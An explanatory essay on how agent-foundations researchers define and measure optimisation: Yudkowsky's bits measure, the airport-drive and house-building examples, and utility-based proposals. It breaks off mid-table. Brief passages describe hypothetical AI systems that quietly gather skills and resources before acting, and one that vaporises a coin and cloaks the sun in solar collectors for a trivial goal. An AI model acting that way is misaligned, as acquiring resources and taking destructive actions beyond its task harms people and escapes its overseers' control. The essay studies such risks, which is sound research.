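# Optimisation as steering the world, and its relation to gaining new abilities

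## What it means to optimise the world

In agent foundations, optimisation means pushing the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what it means for something to have goals and pursue them. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives the example of a detached observer watching a human being. The human reads a manual, drives to a shop and picks up an oddly shaped piece of metal. These actions look unremarkable, but some time later a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. The observer can then see that something has been steering events, even without knowing that the metal was a tractor part. Altair also counts biological evolution as optimisation, although it has no explicit target and nobody directs it.

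### Three uses of one word

The word "optimise" has two more common uses. In mathematics, it means finding the input at which a function takes its lowest or highest value. The function $(x-3)^2+1$ is lowest at $x=3$, and working this out completes the task without changing anything in the outside world. Engineers and managers use the word more loosely to mean improving a product or process. A programmer who optimises a slow program, or a delivery company that optimises a route, usually stops well short of the best possible version.

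Steering the world requires a notion of better and worse, as a mathematical optimisation problem does, but it does not require reaching the best possible outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains about $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost no arrangement of that many atoms is a vehicle. A few arrangements would be faster, safer and more fuel-efficient than the Corolla, so the car is not optimal. It is still optimised, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work as a car.

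The uses overlap in some cases. A computer hunting for a function's minimum is a small case of steering, since its guesses visibly close in on the answer. Altair accepts it as one but resists letting a narrow case define the rest. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known AI safety paper, reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective, which would exclude evolution.

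### Knowing the destination without the turns

The standard example of steering comes from another essay, Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A visitor to a distant city has a flight to catch, and a local friend offers to drive them to the airport. The visitor does not know the neighbourhood and cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but knows before getting in that it will end up at the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and the turns were completely different.

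The passenger's method is unusual because it predicts the end of the journey but not the middle, and it does not need the starting point. Prediction usually works forwards from the present, as when astronomers predict the positions of the planets. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over every minute, one can work out which face it will show after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn, but the same shortcut also gives the face after thirty-seven. The passenger's method relies instead on knowing that the friend wants the passenger to make the flight, plans competently, and knows the city well enough.

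One reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet everybody knows the ball will finish in the hole at the bottom, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another reader replied that the pinball prediction still rests on local facts, because somebody who knew the odds of each bounce could prove that the ball gets to the bottom without considering any final state. With Garry Kasparov, the reply went, odds for each move are not enough, and one has to know that he is trying to win. That seems right for the vague odds an onlooker could supply, but exact odds for every position would settle the chess game as well. A third reader saw no mystery in the airport case, because a room thermostat does the same. Anybody can predict the room's temperature without knowing the weather, even though they would need to know the weather to predict when the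 heating will switch on. Alex Flint later based a definition of optimisation on that kind of steadiness under disturbance.

### Outcomes, orderings and bits

Turning this picture into something we can calculate requires a few concepts, and the drive to the airport can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the drive can end in three ways: at the airport in time for the flight, at the airport too late, or somewhere else in the city. These three make up the outcome space, the set of possible outcomes that an analysis considers. The person doing the analysis decides what to include, and this list leaves out nearly everything, including the price of the petrol.

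A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best. In this example, "elsewhere" is worst, "late" is better, and "on time" is best. The ordering doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody has to hold the preference. Altair therefore calls it just an ordering, which can apply to a probe rolling to the bottom of a crater as well as to a person.

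The default distribution, or baseline, gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser were absent or did nothing special. In an invented example, a driver who does not care where the car goes picks every turn by rolling a die. Out of 64 such drives, on average one reaches the airport on time, three reach it late, and 60 end elsewhere. Optimisation means moving the world's state further up some ordering of outcomes than it would have gone by default.

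The choice of baseline affects how surprising an outcome is. Altair imagines a rocket that carries rock samples to Earth from another planet. Somebody who knows nothing, and thinks the samples equally likely to be anywhere in the space around the two planets, would find their arrival astonishing. Somebody who knows the launch site and how much energy the fuel will release has far fewer possibilities to rule out, and would find it less surprising.

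Small probabilities are awkward to compare, so researchers take logarithms. The base-two logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach it from 1, so the logarithm of 8 is 3. An event with a probability of one in eight, such as three heads in a row from a fair coin, therefore carries three bits, and each further bit halves the probability. Information theorists call this number of bits the event's surprise. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation applies it to the default probability of doing at least this well. For the punctual arrival that probability is one in 64, which gives six bits.

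An ordering of outcomes is enough to choose between actions when their results are certain, but not always when they are gambles. Suppose the motorway gets the passenger to the airport on time four times in five and otherwise leaves the car stuck in a jam elsewhere, while the back roads always get there late. Knowing that on time is better than late, and late is better than elsewhere, isn't enough to decide which road to take. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much better one is than another, for instance 1 for on time, 0.5 for late and 0 for elsewhere. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. It is 0.8 for the motorway and 0.5 for the back roads, so the driver should take the motorway. If there is another flight an hour later, being late might be worth 0.9, which would make the back roads the better choice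 even though the ordering of outcomes is the same.

The warrant for using such numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out for lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- The agent's preferences never run in a circle.
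- Small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem fixes that function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

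### A year of learning to build houses

Someone spends a year learning to build houses and builds none. Has that person steered the world, or only become able to?

In Altair's framework, a state does not rank higher merely because it leads to a better one later. If outcomes are ranked by the number of houses standing, a year spent learning carpentry achieves nothing and ranks the same as a year spent in bed. Likewise, if the criterion is samples safely on Earth, samples in an intact rocket on the far planet rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch. Altair's reason is that one must rank the states themselves before working out the chance that a state will lead to something better.

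That seems incomplete, because anyone betting on whether a plot will have a new house on it in five years would want to know which kind of year its owner had spent.

The other answer is that the learner did change something, since most people, left alone, do not come to know how to frame a roof. If the outcome space includes "knows how to build a house", ranked above not knowing, then the year moved the world a long way up the ordering. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar observation about tools in *Possibilizing vs. actualizing* (2022). Making a hammer makes a house possible, but somebody has to forge the hammerhead, and forging is an effect on the world like any other. But the same argument works for every change. If any difference a person makes can go into the outcome space and count as steering, then the seemingly real distinction between steering the world and becoming able to steer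 it disappears. Benson-Tilsen finds the distinction intuitive but is unsure whether it survives analysis.

A skill also has no destination, unlike the drive to the airport. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, treats the destination as a free parameter of steering. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and an instructor can teach somebody to drive without asking where the pupil hopes to go. The friend in the airport story must have learned to drive and to find a way around the city. That learning took nobody to the airport, but it made the airport reachable, along with every other address in town. Similarly, the house-building learner can build a cottage or a prison and has not yet committed to either.

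### Still no agreed definition

A formal definition of optimisation should tell us how to treat this case. Several definitions exist, but *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the agent foundations research group Dovetail, says that none is currently accepted and that people tend to feel they know an optimising system when they see one. Altair, who writes the wiki, warns in *About this wiki* that its statements about optimisation are opinion, since most researchers would agree with very few claims in the field without changes. Other evidence does support the claim that no formal definition is generally accepted.

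Much of the discussion has taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose community encyclopaedia has an entry called *Optimization*. In December 2024, the entry opened by describing a process that systematically finds better solutions than the one before. The version that Yudkowsky edited in May 2026 opens by calling optimisation a viewpoint that people take on a process when assuming it has a target makes the outcome easy to predict. The newer version therefore locates optimisation partly in whoever is predicting, rather than only in the process, which is a large change after eighteen years of discussion.

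New formal proposals also keep arriving, usually for the purposes of one model. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser as a rule that takes three inputs: an amount of optimising power $k$, a function $g$ that gives each state of the world a value, and a starting probability distribution $p$. The rule returns a new distribution. With zero power it must return the old one unchanged. As power grows, the expected value must never fall, and in the limit the probability must pile up on states whose value is close to the highest available. One rule that qualifies, for a finite set of states, is

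$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two switches allow four settings. People value a setting at 0.9 if both trains run straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula gives the best one a probability of 25% when the power $k$ is 0, about 35% when it is 1 and about 88% when it is 10. The formula is clear and usable, and it suits the theorems Cross and colleagues want to prove. But it takes power as given and returns the result of using it, so it leaves out power that an agent has but doesn't use, such as the house-building learner's.

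Not everyone sees the lack of a single definition as a serious problem. *We are confused about agency*, a LessWrong post whose title quotes a common saying in the field, argues that "confused" is too strong, because statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share many powerful concepts for describing agents. It suggests that agency may turn out to be like biological life, with some common principles, many different mechanisms and no elegant overall theory. Agency is a narrower notion than optimisation, but the same caution applies to optimisation, where different measures may be right for different purposes.

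AI safety researchers want a definition anyway, for fairly practical reasons. Yudkowsky's original reason was to avoid a dispute over words. People can argue endlessly about whether a machine is "really intelligent", but a system with only a weak ability to steer the future can do neither much good nor much harm on a global scale, whatever it is called. Dovetail's aim is more ambitious. The case that advanced AI could be catastrophic currently rests on conceptual arguments, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* proposes to turn parts of it into theorems, which requires defining the terms. The group also bets that general properties, such as how strongly a system optimises and whether it does so only within a limited domain, will help to separate safe designs from dangerous ones.

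*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces through this part of the field a worry about AI systems that bring about a target state of affairs, as opposed to systems that cause harm by accident or error. This worry stems partly from the idea that an optimising process can increase its own capacity to optimise. An AI system that spent its first months gaining skills and resources, and changed little else, would be in much the same position as the learner who has not yet built any houses. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) lists as an open problem whether one can tell from a single state of a system that it will lead to optimisation later.

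## Measuring optimisation by how unlikely the result was

Most of this work starts from a measure that Yudkowsky proposed in October 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It depends only on the outcome, so it can be used without knowing how the optimiser works. The six bits for the punctual drive to the airport came from this measure.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

To apply the measure, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and find the one that actually happened. Add up the default probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome that ranks equal to it or higher. The number of bits is the negative base-two logarithm of the total:

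$$\text{bits}(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\,\succsim\, x}p(y)$$

Here $x$ is the actual outcome, $p(y)$ is the default probability of an outcome $y$, and $y\succsim x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the second best one happens. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so their total probability is 1/4 and the result scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

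Altair's *Draft* works through a case with ties. Somebody flips three fair coins and wants as many heads as possible:

| Heads | Ways to get them | Chance of at least this many | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

Two heads score only one bit, because half of all results are at least that good.

The sum has to include every outcome at least as good as the result, because the probability of the exact result alone doesn't measure optimisation. Any shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had a chance of about one in $10^{68}$, but the shuffler hasn't achieved anything. The sum also helps when the outcomes form a continuum. If all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely and smaller ones are better, each exact number has probability zero, but a result of 0.25 scores 2 bits because a quarter of the range is at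 least that good. Only a result of exactly 0 would score infinitely many bits, which Altair accepts because such a result would be infinitely surprising.

Yudkowsky's first statement of the measure allows outcomes to be counted with equal weight, which can give absurd scores. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post that reviews several proposals, suggested ranking "the laws of physics continue unbroken" as the best outcome, above a huge number of different ways of breaking them. Counting would then give a very high score to anyone who doesn't break the laws of physics. The post uses the default probabilities of outcomes even when counting is possible, so unbroken physics correctly scores about zero.

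The measure is closely related to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will save the world in one position and destroy it in the other, and nobody knows which position it is in. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of disorder to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. If people cared equally about every physical detail of the universe, there would be nowhere harmless to put the disorder, and in Yudkowsky's view the second law would then rule out optimisation.

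### Surprise as evidence

The number of bits measures how surprised someone would be by a result this good if they believed no optimiser was around. People sometimes feel this surprise, as in Altair's description of climbing a hill expecting natural forest and finding a grid of suburban houses at the top. The climber sees at once that the view can't be random and that somebody must have shaped it.

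Yudkowsky concludes that a highly optimised result is strong evidence for an optimiser. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a well-known mistake in statistics. The measure gives a tail probability, which is the chance of a result at least this good if there is no optimiser. Evidence depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of the actual result with an optimiser to its chance without one. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a result of 10 bits. The chance of doing that well without an optimiser is only 1 in 1,024, but the result is still evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done better.

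The objection is correct, but one can fix the measure by stating how strong an optimiser one expects. The same reader allowed that the measure works if an optimiser is as likely to achieve any one number of bits as any other. If, for example, an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11, while the chance of such a score without an optimiser is 1 in 2,048. The result then favours an optimiser by about 20 to 1, which is decent evidence but much weaker than the figure of 1 in 1,024 might suggest. Yudkowsky's essay allows for this, since it treats an optimiser's power as something to infer from part of the evidence before predicting the rest.

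The score also depends on how the target is chosen. If a coin lands 30 times in some random-looking sequence, someone can claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, for a score of 30 bits. Altair admits that any system counts as a strong optimiser if whatever it did is placed at the top of the ordering. Yudkowsky answers that a goal has to shorten the description of what happens. The claimed goal doesn't do this, because specifying the wanted sequence takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips.

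A short description isn't quite enough either. "The coin wants to come up heads" briefly and accurately describes a coin that always comes up heads, but "the coin always comes up heads" describes it just as well without mentioning wants. Talking about goals is useful when we can disturb a system so much that we lose track of its intermediate steps and can still predict a narrow final outcome, as the passenger can on the drive to the airport.

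Yudkowsky says explicitly that this test depends on who is predicting. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a set of moving parts and might never need to consider what the human wanted.

### Absolute, relative and counterfactual optimisation

Altair calls Yudkowsky's quantity *absolute optimisation* because it is a property of a single state. The median state scores one bit, so even without an optimiser, a state picked at random has an even chance of scoring at least that much. With eight equally likely outcomes, a random pick scores about 1.1 bits on average. Altair is uneasy about this and would have expected an average state to score zero and a bad one to score below zero. Altair compares the measure to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

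*Relative optimisation* is that difference. If a system moves from state $x$ to state $y$, and $P_x$ and $P_y$ are the default probabilities of doing at least as well as each, then

$$\Omega(y\mid x)=\log_2\frac{1}{P_y}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_x}=\log_2\frac{P_x}{P_y}.$$

Turning over the last coin, so that two heads become three, counts as 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Turning it back counts as −2 bits, and leaving the coins alone counts as 0, whatever they show. The subtraction assumes that the same default distribution applies before and after. Altair notes that it might not, since our expectations of a system can change over time.

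A canoe adrift on a river gets closer to the sea whether or not anybody is paddling. To account for such unaided progress, Altair's second *Draft*, subtitled "The optimization toolbox", defines *counterfactual optimisation* as the relative optimisation of a particular case over a given time, minus the average over a set of starting states. If canoes released at random places gain an average of 2 bits in an hour, and one canoe gains 5, its counterfactual optimisation is 3 bits.

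The score then depends on which starting states go into the average. Altair's simplest example of an optimising system is a crater on a foggy planet, where space probes land and roll to the bottom. If the average covers only landings in that crater, a typical probe does no better than average, because they all roll down, and its counterfactual optimisation is roughly zero. If the average also covers other landscapes, most of them flat, the crater scores highly.

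Many writers call the absolute number of bits "optimisation power". Altair would keep the phrase for bits of optimisation per unit of time, because power in physics is energy per unit of time. A canoe that gains 5 bits in an hour would then have twice the power of one that takes two hours to gain the same amount.

Plotting the bits against time gives a curve, and Altair sketches three that end high. The first rises exponentially. The second falls for a while and then overtakes the first, as when someone accepts a worse position now as an investment. The third stays low until it suddenly shoots up, as it might if an agent spent a long time learning and gathering resources before using them. The year of learning to build houses is on the flat part of this third kind of curve, where the power is zero. Altair suggests that a dip followed by a recovery could be a sign of an agent, but an observer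 can recognise it only after the recovery.

### Two buttons

One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side. One produces the best possible world by the presser's own standards, and the other produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press. Yet if we rank all possible worlds and ask what fraction are at least as good as the resulting one, the first press scores far more bits than the second. The reader took this as a sign that the measure depends on which world came about, not on how hard it was to get there.

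Most of the gap disappears if the baseline includes the buttons. If somebody with no preference would press each button half the time, the best possible world scores one bit and the taco scores none. The best possible world gets the enormous score only if the baseline is a world without the buttons. That score covers both building the buttons and pressing one, and whoever built the first button did nearly all of the optimising.

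A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a sensible baseline makes the desert taco less likely and worth more bits. The reader anticipated this kind of answer and objected that somebody still has to work out how likely tacos are in each place. The reader thought this was already most of the problem of what makes a task easy or hard. This is a fair objection to using the measure to explain difficulty, because the measure takes the default probabilities as an input. We can still use it to calculate how far a result departed from them.

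### An observer who knows everything

If optimisation depends on surprise, then learning more about an optimiser seems to make it less of one. A programmer who writes a search algorithm and knows where it will end up would not be surprised by the answer, and somebody who knew everything would never be surprised. Another participant in the same discussion concluded that nothing would be an optimiser to somebody who knew everything, and compared the measure to defining atoms by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world.

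Altair replied that the surprise is hypothetical. The measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, and people can assume that even when they know one is. Altair added that the bits measure how much optimisation is happening but do not define optimisation, just as objects have length but having length is not what makes something an object.

A second reply gave a numerical example. Somebody builds a robot to tidy a room and thinks that without it the room would stay untidy with a probability of 2,047 in 2,048. The robot tidies the room, which scores $-\log_2(1/2048)=11$ bits. The score would be higher if the builder were even surer that the room would have stayed untidy. Knowing how the robot works doesn't affect the score, because the probability is for a room with no robot in it.

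This answers the objection as stated, but complete knowledge causes a different problem. An observer who knew exactly what would have happened without the robot would give that outcome a probability of 1 and every other outcome 0. If the room would have stayed untidy, the robot scores infinitely many bits, and if it would have become tidy anyway, the robot scores none. The score can only fall in between, at 11 bits for example, if the observer is unsure what would have happened without the robot.

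The objectors' deeper worry was that the world without the robot is imaginary. The reply was to run an experiment, setting up the same messy room twice and recording what happens with the robot and then without it. This replaces the imagined outcome with an observed one. But one run without the robot gives only one outcome, and estimating a chance of 1 in 2,048 would take thousands of runs with slightly different messes. Somebody would also have to decide which messes count as the same set-up.

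Some researchers doubt that dependence on an observer is a defect. Demski's essay *Vingean Agency* (2022) raises the problem that a certain kind of agency "disappears when we look at it too closely", and a reader replied that the same is true of every abstraction. For example, density and Archimedes' principle explain why a helium balloon rises. Someone who could calculate the path of every molecule would need neither, but they would still be good explanations for everyone else.

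### Taking the agent out of the baseline

In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski points out a more practical difficulty. The random turns used as the baseline for the drive to the airport do not come from the passenger's actual beliefs. The passenger trusts the friend to get there, so nearly all journeys sampled from those beliefs would end at the airport on time.

Constructing the baseline therefore means forgetting that the friend is trying to get to the airport while remembering the car, the streets and everything else. People can do this fairly easily in familiar cases. Demski suspects that a general procedure would need some kind of "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, we can use the measure to check an agent we have already found, but not to find one.

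Altair answered that this kind of deletion doesn't feel strange. When admiring a competent friend, Altair compares what the friend did with what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Altair also thought that averaging over every possible course of events would avoid the deletion, since the average would still include the optimiser but the other cases would outweigh it. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons and get meaningful results, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version could work without already relying on detecting agents. Averaging doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. If every starting state contains a friend who wants to reach the airport, the average includes the friend's success, so somebody must first choose a set of states in which such friends are rare.

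Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as optimising for a goal if she would make the same choice as Bob if she had that goal and knew what he had chosen. Demski calls this endorsement. Unlike Yudkowsky's numerical measure, endorsement is yes or no, so Demski adds a way to compare agents. If Alice would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after hearing Carol's, she trusts Carol more.

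Demski expected these comparisons to form a consistent order, but a reader found a counterexample. Alice has to guess a hidden coin flip. Bob and Carol both look at the coin, but Bob gives the wrong answer 25% of the time and Carol 1% of the time. Dan knows only whether Carol got it wrong, and signals when she did. Alice prefers Bob's answer to Dan's signal, and Carol's answer to Bob's. But if she hears from both Carol and Dan, she should go against Carol whenever Dan signals. So the proposal avoids an artificial baseline, but it doesn't yet give a scale that could replace bits.

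### Trials and effort

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for how many attempts an optimiser made or how much computing it used. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one critic pointed out that a program that blindly tries every possibility will eventually find the best one and get the maximum score. The reply was that limits on resources affect the result. If somebody will destroy a machine in a year unless it produces something, and it spends that year on a blind search that would take a century, it produces nothing and scores zero.

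The critic largely accepted this but noted that the same blind search would score differently if it ran for ten years instead of ten minutes. The score therefore has to belong to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and available time, and not to an algorithm alone. Another possible response is to divide the bits by the resources used, though that raises other questions.

Systems with very different abilities can also get equal scores. Another participant compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem, which asks for a way to set a list of true-or-false variables so that a logical formula comes out true. Subtraction is trivial, but no known method solves every large satisfiability problem quickly. Yet if we choose examples of each that a random guess is equally likely to get right, a pocket calculator doing the subtraction scores as many bits as a machine that could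 solve any satisfiability problem instantly.

A reader of Yudkowsky's original essay had found an even more lopsided pair of tasks. The first is to write ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The second is to write ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task takes real skill and a beginner could program the first in a few lines.

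Yudkowsky replied that the first task really is harder for someone who guesses at random and has only a black box to check each answer. It looks easy to us because we think of the short program immediately and don't notice the work of inventing it. Yudkowsky wanted to treat bits as the basic quantity and "impressiveness" as a more complicated one built from it, which would depend on the mind doing the judging. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, when they wrote it, while the machine had to search for good moves afresh in every game.

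Repetition causes a similar problem. Bits from independent results add up, so a machine scores 3 bits for solving an eight-state puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, although it has not become any better at puzzles. A single result can also be lucky. One remedy is to take the expected number of bits per attempt. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores actions in much this way, averaging over the outcomes each might produce. An action that yields the best of eight outcomes half the time and the worst otherwise scores 1.5 bits.

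The score can also be tiny when the effort is enormous. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin not land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then surrounds the sun with solar collectors to power an endless search for any sign that the coin survived. Since the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway, the AI scores at most one bit. The destruction would show up if outcomes were also ranked by, for example, how much of the solar system is still intact, but someone would have to think of including that ranking.

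Another reader described a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It can work out what it would do if it could act, but it scores zero. Connecting it to a robot arm could raise its score enormously without changing how it thinks.

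## Why measures based on utility have not settled the matter

### What a ranking leaves out

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. On the drive to the airport, with the random driver as the baseline, arriving on time scores 6 bits, arriving late scores 4 and ending up elsewhere scores 0. The motorway gets the driver there on time four times in five and otherwise leads elsewhere, so it averages 4.8 bits. The back roads always get the driver there late, so they score 4. The motorway still scores higher when a later flight makes arriving late almost as good as arriving on time, even though the back roads are then the better choice.

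*Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates what is missing with three possible outcomes. Achieving the second best should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote the post, first tried weighting each outcome's default probability by how much its utility exceeds the worst outcome's. The number of bits then depends on the share of the weighted total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one.

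This formula fails on the case that motivated it. The worst outcome has a weight of zero, so the middle one of three always gets the whole total and scores zero bits, however good it is. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave up the formula for a different reason, which is that it is too sensitive to the worst outcome. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best one scores 0.81 bits. If we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the best one scores 1.58 bits. They write that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes, but it moves the score towards Yudkowsky's figure. Their objection still holds, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't change the score.

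### Six requirements

In a second post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, stopped trying formulas one at a time. They wrote down what a measure ought to do and worked out which measures do it. Their measure $OP(p,p_a,u)$ depends on the default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that an action $a$ produces, and a utility function $u$. Writing $E_p(u)$ for the expected utility under $p$, the six formal requirements are:

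- Small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing: $OP(p,p_a,\alpha u)=OP(p,p_a,u)$ for $\alpha>0$.
- Adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing: $OP(p,p_a,u+\beta)=OP(p,p_a,u)$.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero: if $E_{p_a}(u)=E_p(u)$, then $OP(p,p_a,u)=0$.
- More expected utility always means a higher score: if $E_{p_a}(u)>E_{p_b}(u)$, then $OP(p,p_a,u)>OP(p,p_b,u)$.
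- Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores: $OP(p,\lambda p_a+(1-\lambda)p_b,u)=\lambda\,OP(p,p_a,u)+(1-\lambda)\,OP(p,p_b,u)$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The rules about multiplying and adding are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. The averaging rule, called convex-linearity, copies information theory, where the entropy of a random event is the average of the information in its possible results. The measure was also meant, informally, to be interesting, meaning that we should learn something from it that we couldn't easily see from the utilities themselves.

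They proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it has the form

$$OP(p,p_a,u)=c\,\big[E_{p_a}(u)-E_p(u)\big],$$

where $c$ is a positive number that may depend on $p$ and $u$ but not on the action. The score is therefore just the expectation of the original utility function with a new unit and a new zero.

The proof uses the fact that any distribution over a finite set of outcomes is a mixture of certainties. The averaging rule therefore makes an action's score the average of separate scores for each outcome. By the multiplying and adding rules, those scores are the same for every equivalent version of $u$. Since they assign a number to each outcome, they form a utility function, $v$. More expected utility always means a higher score, so $v$ ranks every gamble in the same order as $u$. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that $v$ is $u$ multiplied by a positive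 number, plus a constant. Leaving the default distribution unchanged must score zero, which fixes the constant.

Read literally, the requirements contradict each other in one case. If we multiply a utility function by smaller and smaller numbers, the score has to stay the same, but in the limit all outcomes are equally good and the score has to be zero. We can avoid this by excluding utility functions that rate everything the same. One measure that then meets the requirements divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. It gives the motorway 0.76 and the back roads 0.46, or 0.74 and 0.84 if there is a later flight. These scores are sensible, but anyone who can calculate them already knows which road has the higher expected utility.

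MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence that no measure can both meet the six requirements and be interesting, though they leave open the possibility that a clever choice of $c$ would work. Changing $c$ can affect comparisons between situations, but not between two actions in the same situation. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had suggested two scales. The first counts standard deviations above the default average, so guaranteed success scores 1 if the default chance was one half and about 1,000 if it was one in a million. The second gives the best possible result a score of 1, so both successes score the same. The six requirements don't determine which scale to use, even though the choice affects whether a difficult goal counts for more than an easy one.

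Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the requirements. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the worst scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58. This gives:

| What happens | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| The default: each outcome equally likely | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| An even gamble on the worst and the best | 2 | 0.79 |

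MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample is the bottom two rows, where the certain outcome has more expected utility than the gamble but fewer bits. The comparison with the default is even worse for the measure, because the gamble scores more bits even though it is worse than doing nothing and the certain outcome is better. The score can also jump when utility changes gradually. If the worst outcome's utility rises from 0 to 3, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to zero because nothing ranks below that outcome any more.

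One reader questioned whether a measure should follow expected utility so closely, and imagined somebody who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays better, taking it involves more optimisation under the requirements, although the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and a difficult robbery that brings in little money isn't very useful. The two sides disagree about whether to measure difficulty or benefit.

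### Using utility only to rank gambles

The units of a utility function don't matter if a measure uses the function only to rank gambles. Yudkowsky briefly suggested such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It ranks all possible plans by expected utility and calculates the share that do at least as well as the chosen one. If that share is 8 out of 1,024, the chosen plan scores 7 bits. This measure takes into account the passenger's reasons for preferring the back roads, but it needs a baseline over plans. Adding a thousand trivial variations on driving to the wrong address would raise the score of every good plan.

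Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, proposed a measure that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe in the same post. It violates the averaging rule but satisfies the other five. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would have achieved at least as much expected utility as the action did. An action that changes a great deal for a small benefit therefore scores only as high as the smallest change that would have achieved that benefit.

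To measure disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the average uses the probabilities in $p$. Garrabrant's measure of an improvement is

$$OP^{+}(p,p_a,u)=\min_{q\,:\,E_q(u)\,\ge\, E_{p_a}(u)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

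Suppose a task can only succeed or fail, and it succeeds a quarter of the time by default. The smallest sufficient disturbance then raises the chance of success exactly as far as the action did. An action that raises it to one half scores

$$\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2}+\tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2}\approx 0.19\text{ bits}.$$

The table gives the scores for other actions, along with the results of swapping the two distributions and of averaging Yudkowsky's bits.

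| New chance of success | Garrabrant | Distributions swapped | Yudkowsky, on average |
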